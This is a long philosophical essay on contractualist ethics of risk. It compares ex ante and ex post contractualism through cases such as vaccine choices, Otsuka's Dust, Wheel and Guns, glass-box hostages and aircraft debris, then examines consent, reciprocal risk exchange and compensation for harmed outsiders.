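### Aggregation under another name

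Fried argues that ex ante contractualists end up adding gains and losses across people. If *N* people have the same prospects, each person's expected gain is the total expected gain divided by *N*, so whatever is best for each of them also produces the greatest expected total. Suppose the six people in Taurek's dilemma don't yet know which of them will be stranded alone. Each has a five-in-six chance of being in the larger group, so all six want the rescuer to save the five, which is what the safety official would do. Vaccine 2 also has a higher total than Vaccine 1, 9.99 million compared with 8 million.

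James responds by distinguishing between good and bad aggregation. He accepts that officials can't avoid adding up costs and benefits, and thinks they are often right to do so. But they are permitted to use this method only if it improves people's prospects in general and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks it exposes them to. An official who uses cost-benefit analysis to justify a policy like Vaccine 3 breaks the second condition, because a thousand children can reasonably object.

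James contrasts his position with that of the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined people choosing principles as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Such people would choose the principles that made people best off on average. Contractualists let Jeb object as a farmer who lives under a flight path and will never board an aircraft, without asking him to imagine that he might be a frequent flyer.

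The method isn't simply aggregation, since Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3 and would rescue one miner even when doing so means two expected deaths. Fried would reply that such cases are exceptions, because we rarely know enough about individuals to say who faces more bodily risk than the rest. This reply is less convincing in the case of outsiders, since, as Endörfer observes, many real activities have one group that can expect to gain and another that can expect to lose.

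However, James's reply succeeds only when people's prospects differ, because only then can the method lead to a different policy from the official's. Frick's best argument is unavailable in those cases, since we can't reassure the people who lose that the policy was in their own interest, as we could if everyone had the same prospects. A defender of the method must then rely entirely on the claim that Jeb's complaint is weaker than a passenger's.

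### People who dislike risk

Multiplying a loss by its probability treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as exactly a thousandth as bad as death. More cautious people consider it worse than that. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that ex ante contractualists ignore these differences in caution and allow levels of risk that some people could reasonably reject.

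The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a way to represent such caution. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus the difference between the two values, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of the better outcome. Someone indifferent to risk uses the probability itself as the weight, while a cautious person might use its square. Suppose the side effect of Vaccine 1 were only a slight limp, leaving each child with a life worth 9.985. Someone indifferent to risk would value Vaccine 2 at 9.99 and choose it. The cautious person, without being mistaken about the facts, would value it at only 9.98 (0.999² × 10) and choose Vaccine 1.

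If we can produce both vaccines, we can simply let each family choose. But people under a flight path can't each have their own rule about aircraft, so someone has to set a single level of risk for all of them. Scharding proposes working out a population's average attitude to risk and permitting only risks below the level that someone with that attitude would accept.

Her proposal would protect outsiders better than a rule that assumed everyone was indifferent to risk. But an unusually cautious neighbour could object to the average for the same reason that Scharding objects to the ex ante method. It is also odd for a contractualist, who refuses to combine people's losses, to combine their attitudes into one figure. Scanlon's standpoints suggest a different reply, which is to consider the reasons that people in Jeb's position normally have and set aside unusual fears. A normal person is somewhat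 cautious when the possible loss is an arm or a life, so the outsiders' five minutes should perhaps count as ten or twenty, which wouldn't be enough to justify grounding the aircraft.

### Choosing a victim by lottery

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, complains that the ex ante view leads to objectionable rules. A standard example is a lottery for medical experiments. Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 people in a population of a million, and researchers can be sure of finding a cure if they choose one person at random and force them to undergo a fatal experiment. The scheme cuts everyone's risk of death from one in a thousand to one in a million. It is in everyone's interest beforehand, so the Pareto principle supports it, yet most people find it appalling.

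Frick answers that we must judge a procedure stage by stage. Every action has to be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. Holding the draw might pass this test, but if it picks Carol, the researchers must then decide whether to experiment on her. She can now complain of certain death, while everyone else can complain only of a one-in-a-thousand risk. The second stage fails, so the researchers may not carry out the scheme. Vaccine 2 passes because once the doctors have given the injections, nobody has to do anything further for the unlucky children to die. Air travel passes too, since no one ever decides to drop a panel on Jeb.

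This reply depends on a second decision being made. If a machine drew a name and killed that person automatically, the only human act would be switching it on, and at that moment everyone's risk would still be one in a million. Yet making the scheme automatic does not seem to make it any better.

James has an answer that also covers the machine. He says the experiment lottery turns on how much weight people's interest in controlling their own bodies has against the possibility of saving lives, and on whether that interest excludes some reasons altogether, not on anyone's probability of harm. A complaint based on that interest doesn't weaken as the probability of harm falls. It could also explain why nobody may use a billion revolvers to play roulette on a sleeper, even though the sleeper's expected loss is a fraction of a second of life.

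Jeb may want to make the same complaint about falling debris, but the airline would do just as well if he moved away, whereas the researchers need somebody's body and the roulette player needs a target. If that difference matters, outsiders have a strong complaint against people who use them and a much weaker one against people who merely endanger them.

Judging each stage separately also has a drawback, as the mine case shows. Suppose 101 miners know that one of them, each equally likely, will soon be trapped. If the company promises to rescue the trapped miner, each miner's overall risk of death is about 3%, because the 100 others keep working in an unimproved mine. If it promises to spend the money on safety instead, each miner's risk is about 2%. All of them would choose the second promise before the accident. Once Jones is trapped, however, he can object to the company keeping that promise,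 and by Frick's reasoning his objection is the strongest.

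## Judging a risk by the deaths it can be expected to cause

In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz imagined an unexploded mine somewhere in a village field that a hundred labourers are about to till. One of them is certain to set it off, but they will work so far apart that it can injure only one person. You have a device that finds mines safely, and only you know how to use it. You are weak and the weather is bad, so if you go out you will catch pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia for you.

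As Suikkanen explains, ex ante contractualists seem to have to let you stay in bed rather than clear the mine. If pneumonia is a burden of 1, the explosion is a burden of 10, but each labourer faces only a 1% chance of it and so has a complaint of 0.1. Reibetanz rejected this reasoning. We know that one labourer will be badly hurt, even though we don't know which one. Since his identity doesn't affect how bad the injury is, she thought he already had a complaint of 10, so you ought to clear the mine.

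Her method is ex post contractualism. Endörfer stresses that it considers the outcome we should expect, not the one that eventually occurs, although the name suggests looking back after the event. We ask who would be worst off in the expected outcome, give that person a complaint based on the whole harm, and compare it with the strongest complaint on the other side. If we expect a principle to kill someone, the complaint against it is based on death, however small each person's risk was.

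The labourer is a statistical victim, someone we expect to be harmed but can't identify beforehand. A miner trapped underground is an identified victim. Ex post contractualists hold that both have a full complaint, while under Frick's ex ante method only the identified victim does.

### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Steuwer distinguishes the theories using a sequence of cases that Otsuka devised in *Risking life and limb* (2015). In each case, a comet carries a pathogen that will kill millions unless the government acts. One way of stopping it will, as a side effect, cause Bob Johnson in Florida to lose a leg. The other has a side effect in California, which has forty million residents, and only this side effect changes from case to case.

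- In Dust, a cloud drifts over the state and kills the one Californian who has a particular genetic trait. Nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky spins and drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian. Nothing settles beforehand where the ball will fall.
- In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

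In all three cases, every Californian faces a one-in-forty-million chance of death on the government's evidence, and the expected number of deaths is one. But the theories have different implications for where the government should send the hazard.

| Case | Chance that at least one Californian dies | Ex ante, by the evidence | Ex ante, by objective chance (Steuwer) | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
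| Dust | 100% | California | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | 100% | California | California | Florida |
| Guns | 63% | California | California | Disputed |

Suppose everyone has forty years left to live and losing a leg is as bad as losing ten years of life. An ex ante contractualist who goes by the evidence compares Johnson's ten years with each Californian's expected loss of about 32 seconds, and so chooses to expose California to the risk in every case. An ex post contractualist compares Johnson's ten years with the forty that somebody in California will lose. In Dust and Wheel, that person's complaint is clearly stronger than Johnson's.

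Otsuka agrees that Johnson should lose his leg in both of these cases. This may seem to rely on adding up millions of tiny complaints, which would also justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room. He replies that no football fan suffers the viewers' combined annoyance, whereas one real person in California will suffer the whole death that the small risks add up to.

Guns is harder because there is a 37% chance that nobody will die. On Reibetanz's version, a victim has a full complaint only if we know that there will be a victim, so the complaints in Guns are weaker and the government may choose California. Steuwer argues that this can't be right if spinning the wheel in Wheel is wrong. If the wheel had a minute chance of jamming, spinning it would no longer guarantee a death either, but nobody would think that chance made it acceptable to spin the wheel.

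He suggests that ex post contractualists should instead rank people by how they fare in each possible outcome. "The worst-off Californian" then means whoever fares worst in a given outcome, and this will be a different person in different outcomes. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying, the second worst-off 26% and the third 8%. The worst-off person's complaint is therefore worth about 25 years of life. This still outweighs Johnson's ten, so the hazard should go to Florida.

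If we continue the list, the percentages add up to 100, because the chances of at least one death, at least two, at least three and so on always sum to the expected number of deaths, which here is one. This suggests that Guns is exactly as hard to justify as Wheel, but Victor Tadros thinks we have a special reason to avoid making a death certain. Given a choice between one certain death and a gamble with a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two, he would take the gamble. Steuwer objects that preferring the gamble gives less weight to the second death than to the first, although dying is no less bad for someone when a stranger dies too.

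This reply seems correct, but it is awkward for an ex post contractualist. The worst-off Californian's complaint in Guns is only 63% as strong as the victim's in Wheel. To make the two cases equal, we would have to add the complaints of the second and third worst-off Californians, and the individualist restriction doesn't allow that.

### How much of ordinary life the view forbids

Elizabeth Ashford objected in 2003 that ex post contractualism forbids far too much. Many ordinary activities carry a remote risk of severe harm to people who don't benefit from them, and she thought that giving up all such activities would be "extremely burdensome." If enough people face the risk, someone will eventually die. Hardly anyone's reason for driving to a restaurant is as strong as that person's reason not to be killed, so the victim's objection is enough to forbid the activity for everybody. Aaron James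 makes the same objection. Steuwer adds major construction projects and higher speed limits to the activities that would be forbidden, and air travel belongs there too.

Endörfer thinks the objection needs refining. In his view, only foreseeable harm gives someone a full complaint, and many remote risks fall below that threshold. In the simplest case, he says, a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*. He restates this as a chance close to 1 that there will be at least one victim.

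These two tests aren't equivalent. If the risks are independent and *n* is large, a risk of 1/*n* to each person gives only about a 63% chance of at least one victim. For that chance to reach 95%, each person's risk must be about 3/*n*, and for 99% it must be about 4.6/*n*. A risk of 1/*n* guarantees a victim only if it is certain that exactly one person will be harmed, as in Wheel.

Endörfer's own example passes both tests, because ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk and ten injuries can be expected. But a plant that exposes a million neighbours to independent one-in-a-million risks of death passes only the first. If the first test is right, an expected total triggers the complaint, and the neighbours have a full complaint about a death that has a 37% chance of not happening. If the second is right, we need to know how close to one the probability of harm must be. Endörfer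 accepts that ex post contractualists may disagree about this.

On either test, the answer depends on how many people we count. Steuwer illustrates this with a case in which polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this but would give each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state government decides, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, and the worst-off Californian's complaint comes to about 25 years of life. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1% and the complaint is about five months. Suppose losing a finger is worse than losing five months of life but not as bad as losing 25 years. Then the state may not use the chemical, but about ninety counties of that size may each use it, with the same effect on everyone. The state would apparently wrong somebody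 whom no county would wrong, and it is hard to say who that person is.

An ex post contractualist could answer that we should assess general principles instead of single decisions. A principle that lets one county use the chemical lets every county use it, so it covers all forty million people. But this answer strengthens Ashford's objection, because a principle permitting people to make toast covers every slice that anyone makes. If each slice carries a one-in-a-billion risk of killing a neighbour, three billion slices bring a 95% chance of at least one death, and the neighbour who dies had a stronger reason to object than anyone has to want toast.

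### Replies to the charge that it forbids too much

One reply is that banning risky activities would also cause deaths. Suikkanen credits Sune Holm and James with the point that productive activities also save lives and prevent serious harm. If nobody could build bridges or fly, some people would die because help or medicine reached them too late, and their complaints against the ban would be as strong as that of someone killed by falling debris.

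Suppose, for example, that letting ambulances ignore the traffic rules will kill one pedestrian, while making them obey will kill two patients. The strongest complaint on each side is against dying, so the two sides are tied. Endörfer breaks the tie with Scanlon's argument about the two rocks. The second patient can object that if the tie stood, her life would make no difference to the decision. The exemption is therefore justified, but it wouldn't cover an ambulance running a red light to deliver medicine for a cold.

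This reply can justify activities that prevent at least as many deaths as they cause. It can't justify driving to a restaurant, flying to a beach or building a stadium, unless we judge whole industries at once and count the lives saved by freight and ambulances against the deaths caused by trips that save nobody. But a principle could permit the trips that save lives and forbid the others, and the victims of the others would have every reason to prefer it.

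Endörfer accepts some of these consequences. He argues that every plausible moral theory is very demanding in some situations, and that this is excusable in a theory that stops us from foreseeably killing people. Perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people's homes, and perhaps builders should get a permit only if their precautions mean we can expect no deaths on the site. He also thinks that compensation can make many non-fatal risks acceptable. For deaths, though, he keeps the veto wherever the benefits are merely pleasant or convenient, and most people will find it hard to believe that the veto applies to speed limits above walking pace.

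Suikkanen tries to make the view less strict by adding a second kind of complaint. On his "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, people look back on life under a principle and may object both to the harms they suffered and to the risks they had to live with. The sleeper can complain about the danger even if the shooter's gun doesn't fire, and about both the danger and being killed if it does. An attraction of this version is that people who are never hurt also have a grievance. On the simpler version only the eventual victim has one, so it is unclear who could object to Russian roulette once the chamber turns out to be empty.

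He uses these additional complaints to justify choosing Frick's Vaccine 2, which has a 0.1% chance of failing each child, over Vaccine 1, which paralyses one leg in every child. On the scale used earlier, a paralysed leg is a loss of 2 and death is a loss of 10. Suppose that a complaint about living with a risk equals *w* times the expected loss. Every child's complaint against Vaccine 1 is then 2 + 2*w*, and the complaint of a child who dies under Vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01*w*. The complaint against Vaccine 1 is larger only if *w* is more than about 4.

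So having faced a risk must count for over four times as much as the expected loss. That seems a lot, particularly as the formula counts the paralysed leg twice, once as a harm and again as a "risk" with a probability of 100%. Suikkanen doesn't settle on a weight, but argues that some version of his theory will match the right verdicts, whatever they are. This shows that an ex post contractualist can avoid absurd prohibitions, but if we choose the weight to fit verdicts we already accept, the theory can't help us decide a case we are unsure about.

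### The charge that the ex ante view aggregates in secret

Ex ante contractualists avoid most of these difficulties, but Rüger argues that they do so by giving up what made contractualism attractive. In his main example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones. The heavy glass will stop the bullets, but it will crack and leave each hostage with a slight permanent disfigurement. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone.

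A life in full health is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to spare her, because she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5. But suppose the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 (25/26 × 10). If he shoots at the others, they are worth 9.52 (1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5). Under the ex ante Pareto principle, you should therefore have the person in the ordinary box killed.

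Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make this difference. Someone is in the ordinary box either way, and her death spares other people only a minor injury.

The number of heavy boxes also affects the verdict. You should spare the ordinary box if there are 19 heavy ones, but not if there are 21. The verdict changes at 20, because 20 × 0.5 = 10, and a utilitarian's answer would change at the same point. Yet no hostage's possible injury gets better or worse as the villain adds boxes. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating," since a larger group lowers each person's chance of being the one who dies. That is a fair description, because the method never adds one hostage's loss to another's. But if Zeta was in the ordinary box all along, she gains nothing from the additional boxes.

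Rüger's variation on Frick's vaccine cases makes the problem worse. Vaccine 3 does not work for a thousand children because of a gene they carry, and Frick ranks it below Vaccine 1 if we know who they are. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested every child and found exactly a thousand with the gene, but that their computer system breaks down before they tell anyone the results. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of a full recovery, as with Vaccine 2, so the vaccine moves from the bottom of Frick's ranking to the top, and the computer fault has made it permissible, on his view, to let a thousand children die.

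He recognises that the number of people matters to ex post contractualists too, because adding workers to a mine makes it likelier that someone will die there. But he considers this a different and less troubling kind of aggregation, since one person suffers the whole harm. He also denies that his side must abandon the trapped miner in Frick's example to save an average of two others. If 100 other miners are each made two percentage points safer, he puts the chance of saving at least two lives at about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account.

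### Discounting by objective chance

Steuwer agrees that painting the boxes shouldn't matter, but he doesn't accept the ex post view. Instead, he keeps the ex ante method and replaces evidence-relative probability with objective chance. In Dust, one particular Californian already has the trait, and she is certain to die if the cloud goes to California. She therefore has a full complaint, even though nobody can name her. In Wheel, no such person exists when the government decides. Each Californian has an objective chance of death of one in forty million, so each has only a tiny complaint.

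Steuwer defends this by asking whom a government official would be addressing if she apologised. She could apologise to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name. She could also apologise to "the Californian with the genetic trait, whoever you are," and she would be speaking to exactly one person. But if she addresses "whoever the ball will hit" before the wheel spins, she is speaking to nobody in particular. He concludes that a contractualist, who owes a justification to each separate person, owes none to "whoever the ball will hit," who is a composite of different people in different possible futures.

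Johnson can argue on his own behalf that if the government takes his leg to avoid spinning the wheel, there will never be an answer to the question of whose life he saved. He can add that no Californian could have demanded the sacrifice, because each of them would be obliged to call an ambulance to save his leg, even if it had a one-in-forty-million chance of skidding and killing the caller. If they may not put their own tiny risk ahead of his leg, they can hardly complain that the government didn't do it for them.

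This is a good argument about each Californian separately. But someone who shares Otsuka's judgement about Wheel will say that it leaves out the most important fact, that one of them will die.

Steuwer also thinks it is worse to be doomed than to be luckless. People who lose a fair lottery can at least be told that they might have won, while someone who never had a chance has a further grievance. He illustrates this with a story from the Second World War that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. Pilots at a Pacific air base had a 25% chance of surviving their missions. Under a proposed alternative, half would carry more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have to fly. Each pilot's risk of death would have fallen from 75% to 50%, but the base rejected the plan.

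Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes were short of fuel, because the pilots in those planes would still be doomed at take-off. Nir Eyal instead explains the objection by saying that under the plan the commanders would be killing the pilots, whereas otherwise the enemy would. In reply, Steuwer imagines that saboteurs drained the fuel and the commanders only have to decide whether to call the planes back, and he reports that his reaction stays the same. Other people may react differently. The plan would save a quarter of the pilots, and many of them might have voted for it when they didn't know which planes would be short of fuel.

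### Objections to the middle position

The position depends on there being objective chances. If earlier causes settle everything that happens, someone was always going to be under the ball, and Wheel is another version of Dust. Rüger doubts that such chances exist and thinks relying on them makes a moral theory less attractive.

Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even if the exact force on a coin determines how it lands, people can choose only to flip it, not to flip it with that exact force. Nothing we could describe in terms of people and coins settles the result. He applies the same reasoning to road deaths, building accidents and falling aircraft parts. Nothing at the level of people and machines settles beforehand who the victim will be, so the complaints stay small and Ashford's objection doesn't apply.

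The distinction between luckless and doomed victims does apply to medicine. Suppose a vaccine against a painful but harmless illness kills one person in several million. If a random mutation causes the deaths, the victims are luckless and we may vaccinate. If an undetectable genetic trait causes them, the victims are doomed, and on this view each has a full complaint against death that outweighs anyone's complaint about the illness. Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism matters in this way. But a public health agency would then have to withdraw a useful vaccine if a laboratory traced the deaths to such a trait, even though the finding changed neither the number of deaths nor what any parent could know about their own child.

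Another objection is that the view still neglects statistical victims when it is not yet determined who will die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes an indeterministic lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. We can either save those 800 or save one Californian, Ted, from certain death. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, so on an ex ante view Ted seems to have by far the strongest claim. Francis considers this plainly false. In a more extreme version, we can save either Ted's left hand or a trillion lives on a distant planet so populous that each inhabitant's risk is one in a million.

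Steuwer still thinks the government may spare Johnson's leg in a milder case, in which the wheel drops ten balls and kills ten Californians. He argues that describing the choice as ten lives against a leg assumes the ex post view from the start, when we could equally describe it as a small reduction in many people's risk against a leg. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, because millions of people face a small risk and some of them will die. Pointing out that some will die, he says, doesn't beg the question.

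Steuwer allows an exception. A large enough number of statistical deaths could override what we owe to one person, just as most people who believe in rights think we may override them to prevent a catastrophe. This exception probably covers the trillion case. It is less clear that 800 deaths would be enough, and if they are, the exception will cover much of public policy. Frick's appeal to overall well-being faces a similar difficulty. Francis points out that if the additional principle can determine when to save the many without letting headaches outweigh deaths, it is hard to see why we still need the ex ante complaints.

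### Whether it matters that the victim is fixed but unknown

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether a victim's complaint is weaker because we can't name her, even though it is already determined who she is. The second is whether her complaint would be weaker still if that had not yet been determined.

There is a strong case for answering no to the first question. Suppose a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and must give them both the same drug. She doesn't know who has which disease. Whichever drug she picks will help one patient at the other's expense, so, as Steuwer says, she would be deceiving herself if she reasoned that their interests coincide because each has a 50% chance of having either disease. The person in the ordinary glass box is in the same position. She might have agreed to the shot if we had asked her, but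 only because she didn't know where she was, and a guardian who had all the facts would have refused.

Frick could reply that we can act only on the information we have. That is true, but we know that someone is in the ordinary box and will die if the villain shoots at it, and we can act on that without knowing who she is.

In Wheel, by contrast, no guardian could refuse on the basis of better information, because none exists. This difference matters in practice. When a victim is fixed, a test might find her in time to move her out of danger. A plant manager whose emissions are deadly only to people with a rare heart defect therefore has a reason to pay for screening, which is absent in Wheel because no test could find the victim in advance.

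But it is doubtful that the difference can support everything Steuwer wants it to. In the example of the field with the mine, if the foreman has already given each labourer a strip of ground, one of them is doomed, and you must get out of bed. If he plans to draw lots for the strips in the morning, and the draw is a matter of objective chance, each labourer has only a 1% risk and a complaint of 0.1 against your pneumonia. On this view you may stay in bed, at least until he holds the draw. It is hard to believe that what you owe the labourers tonight depends on whether the foreman has already assigned the strips.

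## Consent, reciprocity and compensation

Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about how strongly Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, can complain, but both compare his complaint with a passenger's. Jeb might object that nobody asked him and that he gains nothing from air travel. The airline could reply that he did consent, that he would have consented, that he benefits from risks other people bear, or that it will compensate him.

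### A veto for everyone

Consent usually matters a great deal to what we may do to one another. A surgeon may impose a 1 in 1,000 risk of death on a patient who has agreed to an operation, but may not impose even a much smaller risk on a patient who has refused. We could require consent for all risks, so that nobody may fly over Jeb's farm unless he agrees.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work. You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because the smoke is bad for my health. The result would be "a society of stalemates." A single refusal would block a project even if almost everyone agreed to it. Suppose a plant needs permission from a million neighbours, who decide independently and each have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree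 is about 1 in 22,000. People who don't mind the risk might refuse too, since the last person to sign can demand a large share of the profits.

Giving everyone a veto over risks doesn't always make people safer. If the neighbours of a nuclear plant block it, the electricity may come from a coal plant whose neighbours never agreed to breathe its smoke. When all the options put somebody at risk, a rule that requires everyone's consent rules out every option.

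If a majority vote replaced unanimous consent, the people who lost the vote would face a risk they hadn't accepted. They couldn't opt out, because a leak from the plant would reach their houses too. In medicine, by contrast, a patient can refuse an operation without stopping other patients from having theirs. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that informed consent therefore doesn't carry over to decisions about groups. Besides the problem that unanimity gives each person a veto, it is also often unclear who belongs to the affected group, and asking people to accept or reject a finished plan gives them no say in drawing it up.

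Actual consent is more practical when a few people face a large risk. The owner of plant A, whose ten neighbours each face a 1 in 500 risk of death per year, could ask all ten for consent and offer to buy the house of anyone who refuses. Nobody can do this for ten million people under flight paths.

### What Jeb did or would agree to

The airline might say that Jeb has tacitly consented by staying on his farm. John Locke argued similarly that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

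Jeb's staying could amount to consent if, for example, he bought the farm after the route opened, knew about the debris, paid less because of it and could have bought a similar farm elsewhere. But if he was born there, his staying shows only that he would rather face the debris than leave home. On Endörfer's figures, the risk is equivalent to losing fifty cents over a lifetime, so we already knew that it was small compared with the cost of moving. The harder it is for people to leave, the greater the risk they would "accept" by staying, so a company could get tacit consent most easily from people too poor to move.

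Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if we asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient, because they can't ask him and the treatment is for his own good. Neither reason applies to Jeb. The airline could ask him, and he would probably say no.

Contract theorists often imagine people choosing principles without knowing their own position in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the principles with the best average outcome, whereas John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. If they had to decide whether to allow air travel without knowing whether they would be passengers or farmers on the ground below, Harsanyi's choosers would allow it, because the passengers gain far more than the farmers can expect to lose. Choosers who applied Rawls's rule strictly to this one decision might forbid it because a crash could injure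 a farmer in his field.

Hansson observes that nobody has found one rule for decisions under risk that everyone choosing without knowing who they are would have to accept. If they agree only because they all use the same rule, the rule settles the question and their agreement adds nothing. He also argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), that not knowing who you are is quite unlike the uncertainty people face about real accidents, so imagining it doesn't help us judge real risks.

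In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm objects to inferring consent from people's preferences, even when we know those preferences perfectly. A voter who has read about only one of two candidates may prefer that candidate, but this doesn't entitle us to cast her vote for him or her. She would lose the chance to decide for herself once she knew enough.

Hypothetical consent thus adds little to the claim that a risk is justifiable. If Jeb would agree because there are good reasons to allow flights, we can appeal to those reasons directly. But if he would agree only for reasons peculiar to him, the airline should ask for his actual consent.

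### Exchanging risks

Hansson starts from a right not to face risks that other people create, and asks what can override it. He rejects the safety official's answer that a greater benefit to anybody is enough. Requiring a greater benefit for the exposed person is too strict, because strangers' driving is of no use to her, so she could stop all of it. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls these the "collectivist" and "individualist" principles, and describes finding a principled compromise between them as a major challenge for the field.

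Hansson looks for the compromise by taking a wider view of how people benefit. If you are allowed to drive near me, then I am allowed to drive near you, and we may both prefer this to a ban. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Suppose a factory near your home pollutes your air to make something that a stranger uses and you don't, while a distant factory pollutes the stranger's air to make something you use. Each of you then bears a risk for the other's benefit.

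However, a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson thinks these workers could object that they don't get a fair share of the advantages. He concludes that we may expose someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

Someone who drives to work every day can easily accept other people's driving on these terms, since she imposes much the same risk as she faces. The principle is harder to apply to a man who never drives. Each year about 1 in 44,000 Americans is killed by a car while on foot, and at $10 million per death, that risk amounts to a loss of about $230 a year. He gains nothing from being allowed to drive, but lorries supply the shops he goes to, and an ambulance would come if he had a heart attack. These benefits are probably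 worth more to him than $230 a year.

That makes road transport advantageous to him, though not necessarily fair. If his town builds fast roads without pavements, drivers get most of the benefit and he gets much of the danger. On Hansson's principle he can insist on safe crossings, lower speed limits or a decent bus service, but not on a ban. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson adds that the system may have to correct for inequalities due to disease and disability, which would help someone who can't drive because of poor eyesight.

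Jeb's position is less clear. He gains nothing from aviation, but he may benefit from hospitals, vaccines and roads, all of which put other people at some risk. If the "system" includes everything, it surely benefits him, but it could then also include much worse risks than those from aircraft. Suppose it benefits him by $10,000 a year overall. A factory could expose him to a danger equivalent to losing $1,000 a year, and the system would still benefit him. If we consider aviation alone, he doesn't benefit, and we return to the rule that allowed anyone to stop other people from driving.

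So the requirement of equity must be what rules out the factory, and Hansson acknowledges that his principle needs to be more specific. Still, under the principle, the airline must justify flying over Ms. Smith's house by giving reasons for exposing her in particular, and it isn't enough that the risk is worth taking overall.

### Leaving nobody worse off

Morgan-Knapp's rule is stricter because it requires that each socially beneficial activity, taken separately, not be expected to leave anyone worse off. He derives it from a form of contractualism based on ex ante consent, and offers it as support for critics of cost-benefit analysis and advocates of the precautionary principle. Under his rule, an airline can't justify putting Jeb at risk by citing the benefits he gets from hospitals. It must either remove the risk or give him something in return.

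Compensating people needn't cost much when each person's risk is tiny. Paying ten million outsiders fifty cents each would cost airlines $5 million, which they could raise by charging each of a hundred million passengers five cents. Delivering the payments would cost more than the payments, so it might be better to spend the money on rural clinics, although anyone who lived too far from a clinic would still go uncompensated.

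The rule's result still depends partly on what counts as a single activity. The man who never drives probably gains from road transport as a whole, but if regulators treat weekend pleasure drives as a separate activity, he gains nothing from them and drivers would owe him something.

The rule can also be too permissive. Plant A's owner could pay each neighbour $20,000 a year, which at $10 million per death covers a 1 in 500 risk, but British regulators would still find that risk unacceptable. The man who plays roulette on a sleeper with a billion revolvers could also compensate his victim. The sleeper's risk counts as a loss of about a sixth of a cent, so leaving a penny on the bedside table would improve the sleeper's prospects. Morgan-Knapp's rule doesn't permit the game, because it covers only socially beneficial activities. But the sleeper would hardly think the penny was enough, which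 suggests that leaving people no worse off doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable.

### What the airline owes Jeb after the accident

In Endörfer's example, debris from an aircraft hits Jeb while he is tilling his field, and he loses his left arm. Endörfer agrees with Kumar that Jeb should have a claim to compensation, but argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the amount should match the injury.

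He accepts that they can explain why Jeb should get something. Once airlines have taken every precaution, compensation is the only way left to improve the outsiders' prospects. If it is affordable, the outsiders can reasonably reject a principle that allows flying without it. But several compensation schemes improve their prospects equally. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for losing an arm, and ten of the ten million outsiders can be expected to lose one.

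| Scheme | Payment to every outsider beforehand | Payment to each injured person | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | None | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Flat payment | $0.50 | None | $5 million |
| Both | $0.50 | $500,000 | $10 million |
| Double flat payment | $1 | None | $10 million |

An outsider who is indifferent to risk values the insurance at fifty cents, the same as the flat payment, and would prefer a flat payment of $1 to either. Ex ante contractualists therefore have to say that nobody could reasonably reject the larger flat payment in favour of insurance. When Jeb loses his arm, they must tell him that the dollar he has already received is all he is owed. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. Paying for both the risk and the injury doesn't avoid the objection, because a flat payment twice as large is worth just as much beforehand.

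One reply is that we have a duty to help injured people when we can do so with little sacrifice, even if nobody has wronged them. Endörfer asks how much help this requires. If we need only stop the bleeding and drive Jeb to hospital, he is left far worse off than he could be. If the help is worth $500,000, it would also answer his complaint under ex post contractualism, so the ex ante view would lose the advantage of forbidding less. But it would lose this advantage only for injuries that money can fully compensate for. If the debris kills people, ex post contractualism still forbids much more.

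Cai argues that a guarantee of compensation would make everyone at risk less afraid. Endörfer answers that people aren't usually terrified of such small risks, and that a slightly larger flat payment could make up for any fear they do have.

Endörfer replies similarly to the suggestion that cautious people would prefer insurance. He says they too would take the flat payment if it were big enough, say $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but he points out that contractualists can't object to the total, and that each passenger's share of the extra cost might be small.

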